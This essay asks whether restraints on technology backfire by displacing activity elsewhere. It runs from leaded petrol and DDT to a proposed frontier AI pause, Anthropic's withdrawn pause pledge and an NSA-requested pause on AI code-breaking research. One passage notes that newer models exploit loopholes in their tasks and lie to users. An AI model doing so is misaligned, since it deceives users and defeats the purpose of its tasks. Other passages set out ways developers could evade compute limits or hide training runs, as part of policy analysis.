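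To replace the lead, refiners changed how they processed crude oil, which could raise the amount of benzene, a cause of leukaemia, in petrol. Some added ethanol or MTBE, which leaked from underground tanks and gave drinking water a foul taste. These changes did harm, but much less than lead did. Catalytic converters removed most of the benzene from the exhaust. Leaded petrol ruins the converters, so once carmakers had fitted them, most drivers had no use for it.

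There was some evasion. In the early 1980s, more than a tenth of American drivers whose cars needed unleaded petrol used leaded because it was cheaper. The main manufacturer of the lead additive, now called Innospec, kept selling it in poorer countries, and in 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia. Those countries already used leaded petrol, so the bribes mostly prolonged an existing harm. Many small aeroplanes still burn leaded fuel.

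### Did banning DDT kill millions?

The novelist Michael Crichton said in 2003 that the ban on DDT had killed tens of millions of poor people. Many others have said the same, often blaming Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that turned Americans against the insecticide. If they were right, the ban would be the deadliest backfire on record.

The ban still allowed countries to use DDT against malaria, though the accusation assumes it stopped them. The American order of 1972 ended nearly all spraying of crops with DDT in the United States, where malaria had disappeared about 20 years earlier. It exempted disease control and did not stop exports, and American factories went on shipping DDT abroad for years. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that took effect in 2004, also allows countries to use DDT against insects that carry disease. India has continued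 to make and spray it.

The worldwide campaign to eradicate malaria had also failed before the American ban. The World Health Organization gave up on that goal in 1969, after years of rising costs and growing resistance to insecticides and drugs. Most malaria deaths occur in tropical Africa, and much of that region had never had a large spraying programme that a ban could have stopped.

Resistance is also a reason to think that limits on DDT in farming saved lives. Mosquitoes that survive DDT pass on their resistance, and farmers spraying whole fields exposed far more mosquitoes than health workers did when spraying the inside walls of houses. Scientists had found resistant malaria mosquitoes in Greece by 1951. Keeping DDT off crops should have helped it keep working in homes.

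Sri Lanka's malaria epidemic began five years before the American ban on DDT, though it is the usual example of the ban's supposed effect. The country had about 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946, when it began using DDT widely, and only 17 in 1963. The government then stopped most of the spraying because the disease had nearly gone. Malaria returned in 1967, and there were about half a million cases in 1969. Health workers went back to DDT, but the mosquitoes became resistant, and in 1977 the country switched to another insecticide, malathion. Sri Lanka has had no locally acquired malaria since 2012.

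South Africa provides better evidence for the critics. In 1996 it replaced DDT with a newer group of insecticides, partly for environmental reasons. A mosquito species that resisted them came back, and annual malaria cases rose from about 27,000 to about 64,000 in 2000. Cases dropped sharply after the government brought DDT back and introduced a better drug, but the two changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The epidemic killed hundreds of people, not millions. Some aid donors' reluctance to pay for DDT may well have caused further deaths, but nobody has produced a reliable number.

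The ban did lead some American farmers to replace DDT with methyl parathion. This chemical breaks down faster and so does less lasting damage to wildlife, but it is far more poisonous to the people who spray it. Officials delayed the ban by six months, partly to teach farmers how to handle the substitutes.

### What predicts displacement

Six conditions help explain why some restraints held and others did not. In the formula R(h − dk), d is the share that reappears, and the substitute's harm determines k. A ready substitute raises d, and mobile people and equipment, strong demand and poor detection also tend to raise it. Having few actors makes an agreement easier to reach and police, but one cheat then matters more. Broad coverage leaves fewer places or products for the activity to move to. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

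| Case | Substitute and its harm | Mobile? | Demand | Easy to detect? | Actors | Coverage | What reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reactors | Mostly coal, deadlier | Partly | Strong | Yes | Few | One country | Nearly all the power |
| Reactors never built | Coal and gas, deadlier | No | Weaker after 1974 | Yes | Few | By country | Unknown |
| US stem cell funding | Other funding, similar | Yes | Strong | Yes | Many | Federal money | Much of the work, later |
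| Gene-editing rules | Other research, safer | Yes | Strong | Partly | Many | By country | Very little |
| Risky virus research | Other research, safer | Partly | Moderate | Partly | Few | Federal money | Nothing known |
| Prohibition | Illegal drink, often worse | Yes | Strong | No | Millions | One country | Perhaps 60–70% |
| CFCs | Other gases and methods, milder | Yes | Strong at first | In the air | Few makers | Nearly worldwide | A few percent |
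| Indian Bt cotton | Illegal seed, similar | Yes | Strong | No | Many | One country | More than the legal crop until 2005 |
| Brazilian soybeans | Smuggled seed, similar | Yes | Strong | No | Many | One country | 18–45% |
| Battleships | Cruisers, less powerful | Partly | Strong | Yes | Five | Largest ships | Part of the tonnage |
| Nuclear tests | Underground tests, little fallout | Yes | Strong | Mostly | Three | All but underground | Most tests |
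| Missile launchers | More warheads, more dangerous | Yes | Strong | Launchers only | Two | Launchers | Warheads, mostly planned already |
| Germ weapons | Secret programme, similar | Yes | Strong in one state | No | Few | Most large states | A huge Soviet programme |
| Encryption exports | Foreign software, similar | Yes | Strong | No | Many | One country | Unknown |
| Satellite exports | European satellites, similar | Partly | Strong | Yes | Few | One country | Some sales |
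| AI chips for China | Huawei, smuggled and rented chips | Yes | Strong | Partly | Few makers | US and some allies | Perhaps half |
| ChatGPT in Italy | VPNs and other tools, similar | Yes | Strong | Partly | Many | One company | Unknown |
| Singapore data centres | Johor, dirtier power | Yes | Strong | Yes | Few | One country | Unknown, possibly most |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Other research, safer | Yes | Could wait | Partly | Few | Open science | Nothing known |
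| Human cloning | Fertility treatment, safer | Yes | Weak | No | Few | Dozens of countries | No confirmed births |
| Leaded petrol | Other additives, milder | Partly | Fell with new cars | Yes | Few makers | By country | Little |
| DDT on crops | Other insecticides, some deadlier to workers | Yes | Strong | Yes | Many | By country | Much of the spraying |

The quality of the substitute seems to matter most. CFCs and alcohol were both portable and profitable to smuggle. But drivers no longer wanted CFCs once they had new air conditioners that ran on a substitute, and drinkers in 1925 had no comparable substitute for whiskey.

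Several cases do not fit the conditions well. The German reactors were easy to watch and had few owners, all of whom obeyed, yet other sources replaced nearly all the power, which was possible because burning coal was legal. Leaded petrol disappeared with little displacement even though governments acted decades apart. Gene editors could move easily between countries with very different rules, but the rules led hardly any of them to move. The test ban had a displacement rate of about 1 and still succeeded in reducing fallout.

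The conditions also look more reliable than they are, because it is easy to find a pattern in 22 cases when the outcomes are already known. A fairer test would be to score restraints that have just begun, such as the American towns' limits on data centres, and check the predictions in a few years.

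## Would a pause on frontier AI backfire?

No country has paused frontier AI, so nobody can measure what a pause would displace. The conditions that helped to explain earlier cases are mixed for AI. A pause would be easier to enforce because only a few developers can train the most capable models and their data centres are hard to hide. But it could backfire because demand is strong, anyone who obtains a model can copy it, and a pause in one country would leave other countries free to continue.

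In the usual proposal, developers stop training models more capable than today's best for a set time, while people keep using existing models. Supporters want researchers to use that time to learn how to control stronger models, and governments to use it to write rules. How much of the work continues elsewhere depends on who stops. If only one company pauses, its competitors carry on, and if only one country pauses, foreign companies do. If all the main powers pause, which means at least the United States and China, the remaining developers are far behind.

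The argument that a pause would backfire has six premises:

1. Rivals outside the pause continue.
2. They reach the frontier soon enough to matter.
3. They are less careful than the developers who stopped.
4. Unused chips and ideas build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends.
5. Developers put their effort into routes that the rule does not measure.
6. Some of the work goes on in secret.

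The argument about rivals depends on all of the first three premises. If rivals never catch up, or catch up but are just as careful, they do not make the world more dangerous than it would have been without the pause. The other three premises describe harms that could arise even under a worldwide pause.

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) made most of this case when GPT-4 was the leading model. Belrose, an AI researcher, also argued that people learn to control models by testing them, and that a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test. Later events support that point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes newer models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Researchers could hardly have studied this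 behaviour as well on GPT-4. But Belrose also thought that research on controlling AI was going well, and the newer models' behaviour is a reason to doubt that.

### A twelve-month pause with a seven-month lead

Estimates of the American lead over China range from six to nine months. Suppose it is seven, and the United States pauses for twelve months while Chinese developers keep up their pace. For the first seven months they are only catching up with models that already exist, so the frontier does not advance. They then move ahead and finish the year with a five-month lead. The best model in the world is now as good as the best American model would have been after five months without a pause. The pause has therefore delayed the frontier by seven months, and the United States has lost its lead.

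A six-month pause would have delayed the frontier by six months and left American developers one month ahead. In this model, a country that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead, and each month it pauses beyond that puts its rival further ahead. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, also think an American pause might gain only about six months.

The result changes if the rival speeds up, slows down or also pauses. The table measures leads in months of work at the original pace.

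| What happens during the twelve months | Frontier stands still for | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps its pace | 7 months | Rival leads by 5 |
| Rival speeds up by half | 4.7 months | Rival leads by 11 |
| Rival works at half its pace throughout | 12 months | Leader still ahead by 1 |
| Rival keeps its pace until level, then works at half of it | 7 months | Rival leads by 2.5 |
| Rival pauses too, and the next country is 24 months behind | 12 months | Leader still ahead by 7 |
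| One company pauses, and a competitor is 1 month behind | 1 month | Competitor leads by 11 |

A pause by the leader would slow a rival that depended on it, and Chinese developers have partly depended on American models, chips and methods. Existing models and methods would remain available during an American pause, so Chinese developers would probably catch up at close to full speed and slow down once they had nothing left to copy. That would put them two or three months ahead of American developers after a year. Their lead could be larger if investors and engineers moved to wherever the work was still legal. Hardly any gene-editing researchers moved because of stricter rules, but most of them could still do their research at home, whereas a pause would stop frontier training altogether.

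Chinese developers have caught up quickly before. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses this to argue against dropping safety rules to stay ahead. If a lead lasts only months, a country that gives up its safeguards to get one loses more than it gains. That is a good argument for keeping rules, but it also implies that a country pausing alone would soon lose its lead. Abiri adds that well-designed rules can encourage innovation, as environmental standards did among carmakers. This doesn't apply to a pause, which forbids the product instead of setting a standard for it.

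The model also gives equal weight to every month of progress. If AI systems take over most AI research, whoever reaches that point first might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. Who was ahead at that point would then matter more than how long the pause had delayed it.

### Are the rivals less careful?

Belrose expected that countries that did not pause would care less about safety. That matters more for some dangers than for others. A careless developer might let criminals misuse a model that a careful developer would have guarded. But Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to control *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. If they are right, a careful developer is hardly safer than a careless one, and a delay is worthwhile no matter who leads afterwards.

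Suppose the first developer to reach some dangerous level of capability has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it is the present leader, and a 15 percent chance if it is the rival. If a pause raises the rival's chance of getting there first from 20 to 60 percent, the overall risk rises from 11 to 13 percent, and the pause backfires. But if safety research during the delay cuts both developers' risks by a fifth, the overall risk with the pause is 10.4 percent, slightly lower than without it. The break-even point is a cut of about 15 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to say whether a one-country pause would raise or lower the overall risk.

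Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questions whether racing to build it is in anyone's interest. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does. In "AI Is Not an Arms Race", a 2023 essay in Time, Grace instead compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by stepping carefully, but someone who sprints for fear that a neighbour will sprint first may drown everybody, so it can be best to go slowly even if others don't. In an earlier essay, "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI", Grace pointed out that people have often held back valuable technologies, so slowing AI down is less outlandish than it sounds.

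The comparison with thin ice works only if everyone shares the danger. If the main fear is that the winner will dominate the loser, coming second is itself a disaster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races may be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of AI along with everyone else. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to win could provoke it to start. If so, the belief that rivals will continue whatever happens is partly self-fulfilling. But a government's intentions are hard to check from outside, and Chinese companies keep building more capable models whatever their government's aim.

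### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company that pauses alone is in the weakest position, because its competitors may be only weeks behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company withdrew that promise in February 2026. It now plans to adopt some safeguards whatever others do, and recommends stricter ones to the whole industry without promising to follow them alone.

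Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change with the backfire argument. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials were inconclusive, and stronger models had appeared by the time the trials ended. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And no company could reach the strictest security level, meant to keep out the most capable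 state hackers, without government help. These are reasons to think the promise was hard to keep, but they don't show that keeping it would have made anyone less safe.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an Anthropic executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its word, and that some of them now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic also earns money from models that the old promise might have held back, so it has a financial interest in concluding that unilateral commitments make no sense.

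Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one firm would achieve little directly. With a competitor one month behind, a year's pause delays the frontier by only a month, and customers can switch suppliers in a day, so the displacement rate is close to 1. But the pause backfires only if the competitors are also clearly less careful. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, which is some evidence that they are not much less careful. Their adoption of these policies also means Anthropic's original commitment did some good by example, and the company may have lost part of that benefit by withdrawing it.

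Under version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic had revised three times by the end of May 2026, the company still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it clearly leads, it will delay for as long as the lead lasts. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic cannot yet match. Neither promise applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

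### Chips and ideas that build up

During a pause, factories may keep making AI chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. The unused capacity that builds up is called an *overhang*. Belrose feared that it would cause a leap in capability when the pause ended, too fast for anyone to find and fix problems along the way.

The size of the leap after a pause depends on what continues during it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Nearly all of that growth comes from two sources: spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and computing power per dollar about 1.5-fold. Better algorithms have also cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the number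 of chips.

The table shows how much larger the first training run after a pause could be than the last one before it. In the rows with limited production, spending on chips stays level and only their quality improves.

| What continues during the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growing chip production and research on algorithms | 12 times | 144 times |
| Growing chip production only | 4 times | 16 times |
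| Limited chip production and research on algorithms | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| Limited chip production only | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

A year without a pause would have brought the same twelvefold increase, so the overhang only returns developers to the old trend. The danger is that they get there in one step. If a developer normally trains a new model every three months, each uses about 1.4 times as much computing power as the one before. If chip production keeps growing during a year's pause, the next model uses four times as much as the last, and testers miss the three models that would have come in between.

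A government could end the pause in stages. If it let the limit on training rise by 41 percent a month, equal to three months of normal growth, developers would rejoin the old trend after six months. As Belrose points out, growth would still be faster than usual during those six months. If the limit rose by the usual 12 percent a month, development would stay a year behind the old trend, but a large stock of chips would be available to anyone willing to exceed it.

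Limiting chip production would shrink the overhang most, but chips have many other uses, from games to science, so governments would find such limits harder to agree on. The problem has also grown since 2023, when Belrose assumed that computing power per dollar would double every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in a decade. At 1.5-fold a year, it would grow 58-fold. But investors would probably buy fewer chips if nobody could train a better model with them, and companies would be using most of those chips to serve customers. Ending a one-country pause would also do little to make the world's frontier jump, because rivals would have kept advancing it and the returning developers would mostly be catching up.

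### Routes that a limit on training does not measure

The main proposals for a pause limit the number of calculations in a training run. Developers could still improve AI in other ways, much as the United States and the Soviet Union could still add warheads to each missile after SALT I limited their missile launchers.

If a pause limited computing power, developers could look for better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A dangerous model that needs ten times the permitted amount would fit under the limit after about two years at the slowest rate, or seven months at the fastest. To keep the limit effective, officials would eventually have to lower it or restrict the research as well.

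Much of that progress would have happened anyway, though, and a pause might not add to it. Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, which takes chips and money, and a pause would probably reduce the supply of both.

Companies could also devote more computing power to running a model. Many models solve harder problems if they can work for longer or compare several attempts, so a company that can't train a larger model can run its existing one for longer. A limit on training does not count the computing power used this way. But if a model became dangerous only when run with an enormous amount of computing power, it would have to run in a large data centre, where inspectors could watch for such use.

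Finally, developers could spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Peter Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic between sites. Lower limits would make monitoring more intrusive by bringing more universities and small businesses under inspection.

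### An agreement written to prevent displacement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement includes measures against most ways of getting around a pause.

| Way around a pause | What the agreement would do |
|---|---|
| Work moves to a country that has not joined | The United States and China recruit others with benefits and sanctions, restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects |
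| Developers train larger models | Ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22 |
| Developers use many small sites | Allow groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored buildings |
| Owners hide or smuggle chips | Locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory |
| Researchers find better algorithms | Restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify |
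| A government starts a secret project | Use intelligence agencies, electricity data, interviews, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice |

Sixteen H100s would need roughly four years to perform 10^24 calculations, so nobody could secretly break the main limit with one unmonitored group. The limit would bar developers from training even a new model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many calculations. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because better algorithms will make models trained at any given scale more capable.

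The clause on research is the hardest to enforce. Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, notes that few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. That safeguard would fail once AI systems could do the research themselves. A government may also refuse to open its military data centres, even if it has nothing to hide there.

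Hiding a large training run would still be harder than hiding the Soviet germ weapons. Such a run may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which at 1.4 kilowatts each would draw 14 to 140 megawatts. Analysts with satellite photographs would have a good chance of finding a site at the upper end, but one at the lower end could pass for an ordinary factory.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China both stopped developing frontier AI, the next country would need a couple of years to catch up. Even a leaky agreement between the two would therefore probably delay frontier AI for much longer than a pause by the United States alone. The side effects of such an agreement are a stronger objection than the risk that development would move to other countries. Its drafters admit that it would sacrifice benefits of better AI, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian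 governments. Belrose thinks that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny, and that countries inside a pause would be tempted to attack those outside. Governments have inspected one another's missiles without creating a world government, but they have never used an arms treaty to try to control research as widespread as AI research.

A pause could also last longer than intended. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, distinguishes moratoriums that officials soon lift, such as the 1974 pause on gene splicing, from those that later become indefinite bans. Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, and would be much worse than a brief one. As with the reactors that nobody built, the harm would be lost benefits, such as medicines that better AI might have helped to find.

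All of this is hypothetical for now, because Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

### The cost of waiting

Peter Barnett argues that if governments wait for clearer evidence of danger, they may lose the ability to impose a pause. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running the finished model may take only a few. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, and inspectors have to watch small groups of chips as well as large ones.

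Peter Barnett rates the ways governments could lose this ability by how easily they could recover it. Better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. Reversing the spread of chips to untracked places is difficult, while the political influence of AI companies is reversible. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the missed chance to ban missiles with several warheads supports the general point that some losses are hard to reverse.

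The proposed remedy is to prepare early by tracking chips and where they go, before deciding whether to pause. This would cost much less than a pause and would also help governments that only want to slow or steer development. But it has its own displacement problem, because, as Peter Barnett notes, a government that expects a ban may stockpile chips before it starts. Acting too soon also means learning less about the technology, as Collingridge described, and the argument for acting before it is too late sounds equally urgent whether or not the danger is real.

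### The dispute over code-breaking research

A narrower pause is already causing an argument. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks that began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause this work. The talks, which included the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, stayed secret for months.

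On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster switch to *post-quantum* encryption, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and did not announce a pause. VandeHei wrote the next day that it was unclear whether every company had complied with the request, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused the work. The NSA is now considering further rules. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work, and companies might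 have to stop customers from using AI to look for weaknesses.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects that this confuses disclosing a weakness with discovering it. Goldwasser argues that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness, but that nobody should slow down discovery, because mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly warns that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

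The backfire argument is stronger here than for frontier AI in general. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third developer, perhaps in another country, could well do the same. A hostile intelligence agency would keep its discovery secret and use it, whereas a company that reports a weakness allows people to replace the faulty encryption. The research that the pause stops may therefore do more good than harm, in which case even a little displacement would make the pause backfire.

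But officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, VandeHei reports, and if Chinese code-breakers depend on American discoveries, a pause slows both sides. It also gives people time to replace the old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Until then, finding more weaknesses in the old methods helps attackers more than users, who already know they have to switch. A pause that covered only the old methods, and ended once the most important systems had switched, would probably do little harm.

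Pausing tests of the new encryption methods would be much riskier. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-assisted findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind one of the leading kinds of post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser judges that the attack they describe would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems now in use, so the result is mostly reassuring. But if the NSA's rules prevented further such tests while companies hurried to adopt the new encryption, an attacker could find a serious flaw first, after everyone had switched.
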